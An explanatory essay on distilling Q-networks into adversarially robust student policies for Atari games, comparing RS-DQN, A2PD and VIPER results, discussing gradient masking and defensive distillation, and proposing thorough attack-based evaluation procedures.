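A high student score is indirect evidence that the Q-network's top choices were good in the states the student visited. It is little evidence that the sizes of the values were accurate, because the student's cross-entropy loss uses only the top choice. Pong, one of the five test games, is also unusually easy to play well with a fairly inaccurate Q-function. Ostrovski and colleagues point out that it has only three actions and that in many states none of them has irreversible consequences. Even their passive networks played it well.

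### Checking the Q-network directly

Anyone who trains a student this way can test its teacher in a simulator that can save and restore game states:

1. Save states from many of the student's games, and from games in which the Q-network plays greedily, meaning that it always takes its highest-valued action.
2. From each saved state, let the Q-network play greedily to the end of the game, and add up the discounted rewards. Compare the total with its highest Q-value in that state. Then restore the state, force a lower-ranked action once, continue greedily, and compare the total with the value of that action.
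3. Let the Q-network play complete games greedily, and record its clean score.
4. Repeat all this for a standard DQN and for a Student-DQN without a defence, each trained with the same settings and number of frames and with several random seeds.

The returns in step 2 must use the same discount factor and rewards as training. For instance, if training limited every reward to between −1 and 1, the test must too. Saved states from the same game are closely related, so it is better to take them from different games. If the differences between value and return have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over 400 independent states has a standard error of 0.025.

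Greedy play is the right comparison because of what the Q-network is trying to learn. Suppose its values equal the returns of its own greedy policy π for every state and action. Then

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation, so Q must be Q*. A test on a sample of states can't establish that Q equals Q*. The test should include the lower-ranked actions and the Q-network's own games, because the passive networks predicted returns accurately but played badly.

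The student's returns would be easier to collect, since the student plays anyway, but they can be badly misleading. Suppose "up" in s₁ earns nothing and leads to s₂, where "up" earns 1 and "wait" earns 0.6, and either one ends the game. The student goes up in s₁ but waits in s₂ because of its constraint. With γ = 0.99, its returns are 0.594 from s₁ and 0.6 from s₂. Now compare two Q-networks, both of which would go up in both states:

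| | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value, network A | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Highest value, network B | 0.604 | 0.610 |
| Student's return | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| Return of greedy play, A or B | 0.990 | 1.000 |

Network A's values are exactly right, but comparing them with the student's returns makes them look about 0.4 too high. Network B's values are about 0.39 too low, yet they look almost perfect. The comparison is misleading even in s₁, where the student and both Q-networks choose the same action, because the values depend on what happens later. If a student plays better than its teacher, its returns can instead hide the teacher's overestimation.

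The two extra training runs in step 4 help locate the cause of any loss of accuracy. If the Q-network from Student-DQN is less accurate than the standard DQN's, having another network gather the data is enough to reduce accuracy. If only the Q-network from RS-DQN is less accurate, the constraint is the likely cause. Korkmaz's performance-drop curves would also be useful for testing whether the lower-ranked actions are in the right order.

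If the Q-network is inaccurate, the passive-learning results suggest letting it play some of the training games, perhaps starting with 10% to 20%. In a simulator that nobody can tamper with, this requires no extra games, because the Q-network's games replace some of the student's. Letting the Q-network play is riskier if attacks occur during training, because it has no defence against them.

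## How robust the distilled policies proved in tests

Fischer and colleagues compared their students with an ordinary DQN on five Atari games. Both used the same standard improvements, such as double Q-learning. After every ten games, the agent played a validation game. For the DQNs and the adversarially trained students, the researchers kept the weights with the highest validation score and used them to play 15 new games under each test condition.

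The main test attack was PGD with four steps and ε = 0.004, or about one grey level. The attacker had full access to the network playing the game and could alter all four of its input frames anew at every decision. Someone tampering with a real video feed couldn't change the earlier frames, so in this respect the test was harsher than a real attack.

### Students with adversarial training

When nobody attacked the agents during training, the average scores were:

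| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 0.00 | 29.33 | 27.93 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 3.33 | 112.66 | 121.33 |
| Pong | 20.20 | −20.73 | 16.73 | 15.87 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | −2.80 | 93.27 | 70.33 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 0.00 | 11,920.00 | 9,293.33 |

The attack ruined the DQN's performance in every game. In Pong, the DQN won almost every point without the attack and lost almost every point with it, while the student's score fell by less than one point. Boxing was the only game where the student's score showed a large and clear drop under attack, and the student still won comfortably.

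The student's robustness came with slightly lower clean scores than the DQN's in Freeway and Pong. In Bank Heist, its clean score was only half the DQN's, but the standard deviations were 165 for the student and 239 for the DQN. The difference of 109 therefore has a standard error of about 75 and could easily be chance.

Fischer and colleagues explain that the scores vary so much because the agents usually learned only the first level of Bank Heist and Road Runner. They scored well on that level and close to zero on the next, which makes the standard deviation about as large as the mean. As a result, only about half of the 15 games give much information about how well the agent plays.

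The Bank Heist scores are also low. A human scores about 753, and agents from later research, robust or not, score above 1,200. The tested agent had therefore barely learned the game. An agent that has mastered the later levels has more points to lose and more decisions for an attacker to change.

The 15 games in each condition all used one set of weights, so the standard deviations measure variation between games, not between training runs. Because the test games were new, the averages are fair estimates for those weights. But the weights came from the best moment of the run, and a student taken from an ordinary moment might do worse. According to *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), which introduced RADIAL, Fischer and colleagues had not released their code or models, so later researchers could compare their agents only with the published scores.

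These students had trained only on one-step attacks, so Fischer and colleagues also varied the number of steps in the test:

| Game | Student, 1 step | Student, 4 steps | Student, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 28.40 | 27.93 | 28.13 |
| Bank Heist | 97.33 | 121.33 | 160.00 |
| Pong | 16.20 | 15.87 | 16.80 |
| Boxing | 62.87 | 70.33 | 66.93 |
| Road Runner | 11,560.00 | 9,293.33 | 7,660.00 |

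More attack steps made little difference, except perhaps in Road Runner, where the decline is still within the noise. This is encouraging, but the 50-step attack is weaker than its number of steps suggests. Each step has size ε/50, so a pixel reaches the edge of the allowed range only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. If the sign flips after 30 steps, the pixel ends up only a fifth of the way to the edge. With steps of ε/4, the attack could cross the whole range several times and correct early mistakes.

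*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences in reinforcement learning, used the same rule with ten steps. It averaged scores over several radii for a DQN that lands a simulated spacecraft. The DQN kept 84.8% of its clean score under PGD but only 79.3% under FGSM, the one-step attack. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön suggest that a single step is enough to cross the network's sensitive regions. Another plausible reason is that FGSM always moves each input the full distance, while PGD with small steps often doesn't.

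### Attacks during training

Fischer and colleagues also attacked agents during training. Their attack subtracts the FGSM step from the frame instead of adding it, which makes the agent's preferred action look better. The agent plays much as it would have anyway, and training seems to go well. But because the agent has learned from frames that exaggerate its preferences, it should play worse once the attack stops.

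The students in this experiment also had adversarial training. Every agent in the table below trained under this attack, and the attacked scores are again for four-step PGD during the test games:

| Game | DQN, clean | DQN, attacked | Student, clean | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21.73 | 22.53 | 32.93 | 32.53 |
| Bank Heist | 220.00 | 45.33 | 238.66 | 190.67 |
| Pong | 20.46 | −12.87 | 19.73 | 18.13 |
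| Boxing | 84.80 | 9.20 | 80.67 | 50.87 |
| Road Runner | 7,066.67 | 1,266.67 | 12,106.67 | 5,753.33 |

The Freeway results support the two-network method best. The training attack cut the DQN's clean score from 33.00 to 21.73, while the student scored 32.93. In Boxing, both agents scored 11 to 13 points lower than their counterparts trained without the attack. In Pong and Bank Heist, the training attack did not lower the DQN's clean score.

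The attack during training made the DQN harder to beat later. Its score under attack rose from 0 to 22.53 in Freeway and from −20.73 to −12.87 in Pong, probably because it had already learned from altered frames. The training attack was therefore mild, and the result isn't strong evidence that a student can protect the Q-network from a determined attacker during training. A better test would use one of the attacks Fischer and colleagues mention that stop a DQN from learning at all.

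The students also got better clean scores in Freeway, Pong and Bank Heist when they were trained under attack than when they were not, for no obvious reason. If the cause is variation between training runs, that variation is as large as several of the differences in these tables, and one run per condition is too few to establish those differences.

### Certified students

For the students trained on interval bounds, Fischer and colleagues measured the largest radius at which they could prove that the action would not change. They searched for it by repeated halving and averaged it over 15 games:

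| Game | DQN score | Certified student's score | Student's average certified radius (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.00 | 32.53 | 2.03 |
| Bank Heist | 222.00 | 154.00 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.20 | 5.13 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.87 | 90.47 | 1.38 |
| Road Runner | 9,406.67 | 5,166.67 | 1.23 |

The DQN's average certified radius was about 0.001 grey levels in Bank Heist and less in the other games. These figures exaggerate the contrast, because interval bounds are very loose for a network that was not trained with them. PGD gives a better measure of the DQN's fragility.

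Pong is the only game with a clear loss of clean score, and the loss is large. The student's average margin fell to 5.13 with a standard deviation of 14, so it must have lost some games. Part of the gap may come from comparing the certified students' final weights with the DQNs' best ones.

Fischer and colleagues take an average radius above 1 to mean that the attacker can change every pixel by one level without changing the action. That holds only in states whose own radius is at least 1. If nine states in ten had a radius of 1.2 and the rest had a radius of 0, the average would be 1.08, the same as in Pong, but a tenth of the states would have no proven protection. In Bank Heist, the radius had a standard deviation of about 0.39 across games, so some whole games may have averaged less than 1.

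The more useful number is the *certified share*, the percentage of visited states in which the action provably withstands a given ε. If the share is 100% for a whole game, the attacker can't change any move, and the attacked score must equal the clean score. A single uncertified state breaks this guarantee. With a certified share of 99.9%, a game of 2,000 decisions still has about two that an attacker might change, and either change could alter the rest of the game. Fischer and colleagues did not report the share, or the certified students' scores under PGD.

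### A2PD's scores

The A2PD students of Qu and colleagues, which learned without seeing any attacked frames, scored as follows over 50 games:

| Game | Clean | 10-step PGD, ε = 1/255 | 50-step PGD, ε = 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34.0 | 32.8 |
| Bank Heist | 1,617.4 | 1,620.8 | 1,606.2 |
| Pong | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 |
| Boxing | 74.2 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| Road Runner | 29,252.0 | 32,076.0 | 30,622.0 |

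The same attacks cut the teachers' scores to nearly zero in Freeway and Road Runner and to −21 in Pong. The students matched their teachers' clean scores in Freeway, Bank Heist and Pong, but not in Boxing or Road Runner. They were also robust to FGSM and to JSMA, an attack that changes only the most influential pixels. Taken at face value, these results are much better than RS-DQN's.

The comparison with RS-DQN in the A2PD paper, however, contains mistakes. It uses the students that Fischer and colleagues trained under attack, and two of their attacked scores are wrong:

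| Game | Clean | Attacked, A2PD paper | Attacked, original | Share kept, A2PD paper | Share kept, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 238.66 | 18.13 | 190.67 | 7.6% | 79.9% |
| Pong | 19.73 | 19.67 | 18.13 | 99.7% | 91.9% |

The 18.13 in the Bank Heist column is the Pong score. The 19.67 in the Pong column looks like 190.67 with a digit missing, so somebody probably swapped the two entries and mistyped one. The wrong entry makes RS-DQN appear to fail completely in Bank Heist, when it kept about 80% of its score. The paper also compares RS-DQN's scores under four-step PGD with other methods' scores under ten-step PGD.

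Percentages of the clean score are a poor measure in Pong because the lowest score is −21, not zero. When scores are measured from −21, the RS-DQN student kept 39.13 of 40.73 points, or 96%.

Oddly, the attack sometimes improved scores in the A2PD results. In Boxing, the students averaged 74.2 without an attack and 85.2 under 50-step PGD at ε = 1/255, a difference too large to attribute to chance across 50 games. Mohan and colleagues also saw a poorly trained agent's score rise under attack, and they warn against reading this as robustness. Disturbing an imperfect player's moves can improve its play, but an attack that does this is evidently not finding the moves that would hurt the agent.

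### Why distillation alone is not a defence

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known attempt to get robustness from distillation, and the defence appeared to work almost perfectly. The method, *defensive distillation*, trains a classifier with a high softmax temperature, then trains a second network of the same size to match the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. It then sets the second network's temperature back to 1 for use. The defence reduced an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% against a digit classifier, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10.

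Within a year, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a small change to the attack broke defensive distillation. At temperature T, the softmax divides the network's scores by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. With T = 100, the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. When the temperature is set back to 1, the softmax no longer scales these large scores down.

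If the top class's score is 5 higher than its only rival's, the softmax gives the rival a probability of 0.7%, and an attacker can use the gradient to find which pixels would raise it. Multiplying all the scores by 100 increases the lead to 500 and lowers the rival's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the probabilities is then also zero, so the attacker can't use it to choose which pixels to change. But the multiplication doesn't change which class scores highest for any image, so every altered image that fooled the network before still fools it.

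Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes. Their attack made the network assign 96.4% of the images to a class they chose, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undefended network, the same attack succeeded 86% of the time and needed slightly more pixels. In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), stronger attacks succeeded against distilled networks every time. FGSM still failed after the division by T, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. A test that used only FGSM would therefore have missed the weakness.

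*Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant. The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues still lists defensive distillation as a defence. But research cited in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) has found that, for image classifiers, robustness comes from adversarial training and distillation only transfers it efficiently.

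RS-DQN doesn't depend on distillation for its robustness, but its tests could run into the same problem of zero gradients. Cross-entropy keeps widening the gap between the student's top score and the others, and nothing in the loss stops the scores from growing. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers for ballot images because training had made them extremely confident. PGD uses only the sign of each gradient value, so it still works when a gradient is tiny but fails when the gradient is rounded to zero.

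### Gradient masking

This problem is generally called *gradient masking*. Harmful inputs exist near the original one, but the network's gradients don't lead an attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six completely and one partly. One of the two defences that didn't rely on it was the PGD adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

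They list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do more harm than multi-step attacks.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients do more harm than attacks with it.
- An attacker who can change the input without limit still sometimes fails.
- Random guessing finds harmful inputs when gradient-based attacks find none.
- A larger radius doesn't make attacks more successful.

A2PD's robustness is especially suspect because its loss penalises the input gradient directly. Qu and colleagues observe that a smaller gradient gives the attacker weaker information, but this only helps if the attacker has to use the gradient, and every attack they tried did. They also cite an analysis suggesting that a wide lead for the preferred action reduces gradient masking. That may well be right, but it still needs to be tested with an attack that doesn't use the gradient.

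The earlier example of a student whose preferred action leads by 0.5 − 40 · ReLU(z − 0.02) shows how a test can pass a student that isn't robust. The slope is zero at the clean frame, so PGD starting there never moves, however many steps it takes. But if the attacker can move z by 0.05 in either direction, any value above 0.0325 changes the decision. Those values make up 17.5% of the allowed range, so a few random guesses would find one.

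*SOAR* (2020) describes a similar case, with a penalty that makes a classifier's loss less sensitive to small input changes. One version kept 89.24% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, but only 2.86% under attacks computed on a different network and then transferred. Starting the attack used in training from an altered image instead of the clean one reduced this gradient masking.

None of this proves that A2PD's students are fragile. They lost a few points in Pong when the attack radius tripled, as they should if the attack was working. In the other games the larger radius made almost no difference, which fits either real robustness or masking. Qu and colleagues could have told these apart by raising the radius until the students failed, or by testing them on the altered frames that had already worked against the teachers.

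RS-DQN's adversarially trained students were also tested only against gradient-based attacks, so the doubt about gradient masking applies to them, though less strongly. It does not apply to the certified radii, which masking can't inflate.

### How to test a student

Even an attack with perfect gradients can miss the worst outcome if it targets only one decision at a time. Suppose three actions have true values of 1.00, 0.96 and 0.20. An untargeted attack tries to make the agent drop the best action, but the agent loses only 0.04 if it switches to the second, whereas it would lose 0.80 by switching to the third. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) also describes step-by-step attacks as short-sighted, because the most harmful plan may be to lead the agent gradually into a trap through moves that do little immediate harm.

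An attacker can learn such plans by reinforcement learning, with the agent's losses as its reward. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that a most damaging possible attacker exists for any fixed policy, and that learned attackers are much stronger than earlier ones. According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025), earlier robust training methods did not defend well against stronger attacks.

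Attacking an Atari agent is difficult because the attacker must choose an entire image, with 28,224 values, at every move. Sun and colleagues got around this by splitting the job in two. A learned "director" decides how the agent's action probabilities should shift, which takes at most 18 numbers, and an "actor" then looks for an allowed frame that produces the shift. Their attack, PA-AD, did more damage than previous attacks across a range of Atari games and simulated robots.

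A thorough test of a distilled student would go as follows:

1. Attack the student itself, with the weights that will play and the exploration noise switched off. An attack that fails when computed on the Q-network may still succeed when computed on the student. Make the attack reduce the difference between the student's raw scores, not its probabilities, so that large scores can't round the gradient to zero.
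2. Vary the steps and the radius. Try 1, 10 and 50 steps, with steps large enough to cross the allowed range and several random starting points. Raise ε from 1/255 until the student plays no better than a random player. If it never gets that bad, or if one step does more harm than 50, the attack needs fixing before anyone trusts the score.
3. Try attacks that don't use the student's gradients. The simplest is to test many random frames within the radius. A better one is SPSA, which estimates the gradient by comparing the outputs for slightly different inputs. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares it with PGD on a range of image classifiers. PGD was stronger on almost all of them, as it should be, and the one type of classifier where it wasn't turned out to have masked gradients.
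4. Transfer attacks from other networks. The Q-network is an obvious source, since it is undefended and the student copies its choices. Another is an undefended copy distilled from the student, the approach behind *Model Mimic Attack* (2024).
5. Train an attacker such as PA-AD against the finished student. If its actor searches by gradient, masking can defeat it too, so this doesn't replace the third and fourth steps.
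6. Include larger natural changes if the student may meet them. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), agents trained with SA-DQN and RADIAL coped worse than ordinary agents with changes in brightness, contrast and rotation. Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also found that certified training leaves directions in which a small change to the image strongly affects the agent's choice. Neither tested a distilled student, but pixel-level robustness clearly doesn't cover everything.
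7. Repeat the whole test for several training runs, and play enough games. With the standard deviation of 165 that the RS-DQN student had in Bank Heist, it takes about 270 games to get the standard error down to 10.

The results should give the clean score, the lowest average score under any of the attacks, and the certified share at the same ε. A student that always takes the same action has a certified share of 100%, so the share means little without the clean score. Attacks tend to overstate robustness, and proofs tend to understate it. If every attack fails in 95% of sampled states and the proof succeeds in 88%, the true share of robust states in that sample is between 88% and 95%.

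## When the student behaves differently from its teacher

The robust students often scored somewhat below an ordinary DQN even without an attack, and the scores alone don't show why. A student can act differently from its Q-network because it reaches states for which it has no labels, because training fits the labels badly, or because its robustness constraint prevents it from matching them. Fixing one of these problems may not help with another, and some of the differences make the student play better.

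### Small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states

Suppose a student picks the wrong action in 1% of states. Its chance of making 200 decisions without a mistake is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A single mistake may do little harm, but it can lead to states the teacher never reached. If the student learned only from the teacher's games, it has no labels for those states and is more likely to make another mistake.

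Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how bad this can get. Let T be the number of decisions in a game and e the student's error rate, and suppose that each decision costs between 0 and 1. If e is the error rate on states from the *teacher's* games, the total costs J satisfy

$$J_{\text{student}} \le J_{\text{teacher}} + T^2 e$$

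The T² appears because the student has T chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can cause up to T wrong decisions. If the student never recovers, an error rate of 1% over 200 decisions leads to about 114 wrong decisions per game on average. If each mistake affected only one decision, the average would be 2.

The bound is better if e is the error rate on states from the *student's* own games:

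$$J_{\text{student}} \le J_{\text{teacher}} + uTe$$

Here u is the most reward the student can lose from one wrong action if the teacher plays the rest of the game. If the teacher can always limit that loss to 3, the student loses at most 3 × 200 × 0.01 = 6. But if one mistake can ruin the game, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

To get a low error rate on the student's own states, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

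1. The teacher plays some games, and a first student trains on its states and actions.
2. The student plays, and the teacher labels every state the student reaches with the action it would have taken there.
3. The new labels join all the earlier ones, and a new student trains on the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the student that does best in validation is the final one.

One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. A human driver supplied the steering labels. Students trained only on the human's laps did not improve with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the student no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Students that learned only from its games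 often got stuck against obstacles, because they had seen no examples of what to do there. Students trained with DAgger also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those positions and the students learned to get out.

You can detect this problem by measuring the agreement rate in both the teacher's games and the student's. If the rate is clearly lower in the student's games, the student needs more labels from those games.

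Student-DQN gets most of DAgger's benefit automatically, because the student fills the replay buffer and the Q-network labels the states in it. However, DAgger keeps every state, while Fischer and colleagues' buffer held only the latest 200,000, so their student could forget how to recover from a mistake it had stopped making. DAgger's guarantee also assumes a fixed teacher and a convex loss, and RS-DQN has neither.

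Attacks create a further gap, because a buffer filled from unattacked training games contains few of the states to which a successful attack leads. A student might resist the attacker on 99 frames, be fooled on the hundredth, and then have to play from a position it has hardly seen. To collect such states in a simulator, one could let an attacker alter the frames in some of the training games and have the Q-network label the clean versions.

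Developers of language models have recently faced the same choice between the teacher's states and the student's. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer, and the teacher gives probabilities for each next token (a word or part of one) based on the student's text so far. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the motivation to DAgger. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used the technique. When it worked, the overlap between the two models' lists of most likely next tokens rose from 72% to 91% on the student's own text. But one small model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning lost those gains when it learned from a larger model with slightly higher test scores. Song and Zheng also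 warn that a capable teacher can mislead a student after the student makes an error. The same could happen with a finished Q-network, which may have poor values for states that only a worse player reaches. In RS-DQN, the Q-network at least trains on the states the student visits.

### Mistakes of unequal cost

In the Freeway example used earlier, the Q-network valued "up" at 1.2186, "wait" at 1.2100 and "down" at 1.1000. A student that waits loses 0.0086 in estimated value, while one that goes down loses 0.1186, about 14 times as much. Cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between these mistakes because it depends only on the probability the student gives to "up". A student that can't get every state right may therefore learn the right action in states where the best actions are nearly tied, but get it wrong in the few states where the choice matters.

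*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the Q-values to fix this. Its method, VIPER, distils a neural network into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs. Small trees are easy to verify but can't copy every decision, so it matters a lot which decisions they get wrong.

They prove that the return the student gives up equals the sum of the value gaps at the states it visits:

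$$R_{\text{teacher}} - R_{\text{student}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_t, a^*_t) - Q(s_t, a^S_t)\,\big]$$

Here a* is the teacher's action, a^S is the student's, and the states come from the student's games. Q is the return from taking an action and then letting the teacher finish the game. This holds because we can start with the teacher making every decision and hand decisions to the student one at a time, beginning with the first. Each added decision lowers the expected return by the gap in Q between the two actions at that state. After T steps, the student plays the whole game.

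VIPER works like DAgger but draws training states in proportion to the weight

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state gets a weight of zero if every action has the same value, and a large weight if one action loses the game.

Bastani and colleagues give a corridor-like example in which counting disagreements with the teacher ranks two students in the wrong order. The best reward lies through a side exit near the left end, and the right end gives almost as much. The teacher walks left and takes the exit. A student that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step except the exit, but it scores zero because it misses that exit. Another student always walks right and scores less than one point below the teacher, even though it disagrees at every step until the last.

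They also tested VIPER on Atari Pong. The teacher was a DQN that won 21–0 from the screen images, while the trees received a short list of numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The smallest tree that reached a given score had this many nodes:

| Score | DAgger | VIPER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 31 |
| 20 | 3,459 | 127 |
| 21 | 7,967 | 769 |

For the trees that played perfectly, finding the exact robust radius at one state took less than 3 seconds with VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds with DAgger's. However, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees aren't the best possible for their size.

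A student can also score perfectly in tests but differ from its teacher in a way that could lose the game. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a verification program found that it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this particular fault. Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree by hand and then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

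A neural student could use the same idea by multiplying its cross-entropy loss by w(s). Fischer and colleagues instead used prioritised replay, which draws a transition more often when the Q-network's prediction error on it is large. A large error doesn't necessarily mean that a wrong action in that state would lose much reward.

The weight has two weaknesses. If three actions have values of 1.00, 0.99 and 0, the state gets a weight of 1, even though the student is most likely to confuse the first two, which differ in value by only 0.01. The weight also depends on the value of the lowest-ranked action, which is often the least accurate because the player rarely tries that action. A sensible version would cap the weights and give every state at least a small one, so that a few bad Q-values can't dominate training.

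### Training that doesn't fit the teacher

Some students are too small to imitate their teacher closely. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees from VIPER perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the teacher well. A student with the same architecture as its Q-network doesn't have this limitation, because it would match the teacher exactly if it had the same weights, but training may never find weights that come close.

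In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied this with image classifiers. They trained a 20-layer network to copy another of the same design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The two networks agreed on only 79.0% of the student's training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes.

How closely the student matched its teacher depended heavily on its starting weights. Stanton and colleagues started some students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the teacher's share was 37.5% or more, but training settled on a clearly worse solution when it was 25% or less. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not help, with 77.1% agreement on new images compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights. More capacity and more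 data made little difference, so they concluded that the main obstacle was the optimisation itself.

Combining random rotations, vertical flips and colour changes lowered the student's agreement with its teacher on the training images to about 60%. A defence also alters the student's inputs, so it may make the teacher harder to match in RS-DQN too. The percentages will differ because Atari games have at most 18 actions instead of 100 classes, but Q-networks have many near-ties between actions that are hard to copy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement was always below 100%, although on small datasets the students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation.

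If the agreement rate is low even on frames from recent training batches, the student isn't fitting its training data, and more labels for unfamiliar states won't fix that. If the teacher has finished training, one remedy is to copy its final weights into the student and introduce the defence gradually. The student then starts in full agreement with the teacher, but it also inherits all of the teacher's weaknesses, which the defence has to remove.

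A student that learns online also has to keep up with a changing teacher. At the rate of policy churn that Schaul and colleagues measured, even a perfect copy of the Q-network from one update ago would pick the same action as the current network in about 91% of states. Most of the differences are probably harmless, since an action that changes so easily likely has almost the same value as its replacement. Lag is a bigger problem when the student is slow to copy real improvements.

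Fischer and colleagues' student, which lagged behind the Q-network, had a learning rate of 0.0002. That was twice the Q-network's rate in four of the games, but in Bank Heist the Q-network's rate was higher, at 0.0003. This may help explain the student's low clean score in Bank Heist, but that score could also be due to chance, and learning rates for different losses aren't directly comparable.

Lag is easy to detect by comparing the student with saved copies of the Q-network. If the student agrees best with an old copy, it is lagging. One remedy is to freeze the Q-network at the end and keep training the student until the agreement rate stops rising. Another is to take the labels from the target network, which changes only once every 2,000 frames, though this adds a small fixed delay.

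### Disagreement that the constraint forces

Suppose a state consists of a single number, and the teacher goes up at 0.500 and down at 0.506. With a perturbation radius of 0.004, an attacker can show the student anything from 0.496 to 0.504 in the first state and anything from 0.502 to 0.510 in the second. An observation of 0.503 could come from either state, and the student has to choose one action for it. Qu and colleagues require a robust student to choose the teacher's action everywhere within the radius of each state, which is impossible here.

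The student can still copy the teacher on both clean inputs if it switches from "up" to "down" somewhere between them. But it must switch no earlier than 0.504 to be robust at 0.500, and no later than 0.502 to be robust at 0.506, so it cannot be robust in both states. A switch at 0.503, halfway between the states, leaves it vulnerable in both. If it instead chose "up" everywhere from 0.496 to 0.510, no attack could change its action in either state, but it would be wrong at 0.506 even without an attack. Certified training can lead to this result if the state at 0.500 is much more common and the loss no longer gives weight to the clean frames.

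The teacher's preferred actions may not even include the best choice. Suppose the values are:

| State | Up | Wait | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 0.506 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

If the two states are equally common and the attacker shows 0.503 in both, then going up or down earns 0.5 on average, while waiting earns 0.9. But the labels are only ever "up" and "down", so cross-entropy pushes the probability of waiting towards zero. The student would have to learn from the Q-values as well, for example by minimising the value it expects to lose:

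$$L_{\text{cost}} = \sum_a \sigma(S)_a\,\big[Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)\big]$$

This loss averages 0.1 over the two states for waiting and 0.5 for going up or down. It depends on accurate values for the lower-ranked actions, so it carries the same risk as VIPER's weights.

Forced disagreement is probably rare in Atari games at a radius of one grey level. The allowed regions of two inputs overlap only if none of their 28,224 values differ by more than two grey levels, and when the ball in a game moves by one pixel, some values usually change by much more than that. To check this, one can search the replay buffer for pairs of inputs this close with different labels. A larger radius will produce more such pairs.

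Disagreement can also grow with the radius when there are few such pairs. In that case, a robust and faithful student exists in principle, but the network is too small or the interval bounds are too loose to separate the states, so a larger student or tighter bounds may help. If such pairs do cause the disagreement, the only options are to shrink the radius, give the agent inputs that distinguish the states better, or accept disagreement where it does the least harm.

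### Robustness that fails to transfer

A finished robust network may not be the best teacher. With image classifiers, a more robust teacher sometimes produces a *less* robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) argue that this happens because the student can't learn to classify some training images robustly.

They identified these images by training 60 classifiers of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each. They tested each classifier at the point in training where it was most robust, and counted the training images that all 60 got wrong. There were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for the much larger WRN-34-10. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so the images are not faulty in themselves.

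The theory uses a two-layer network and two kinds of images. Some contain a feature that the student can represent, and others contain only a feature that it can't. On the images it can't learn, the student has no useful signal and its output z starts close to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If the teacher's probability is q, the gradient of the loss with respect to z is

$$\sigma(z) - q$$

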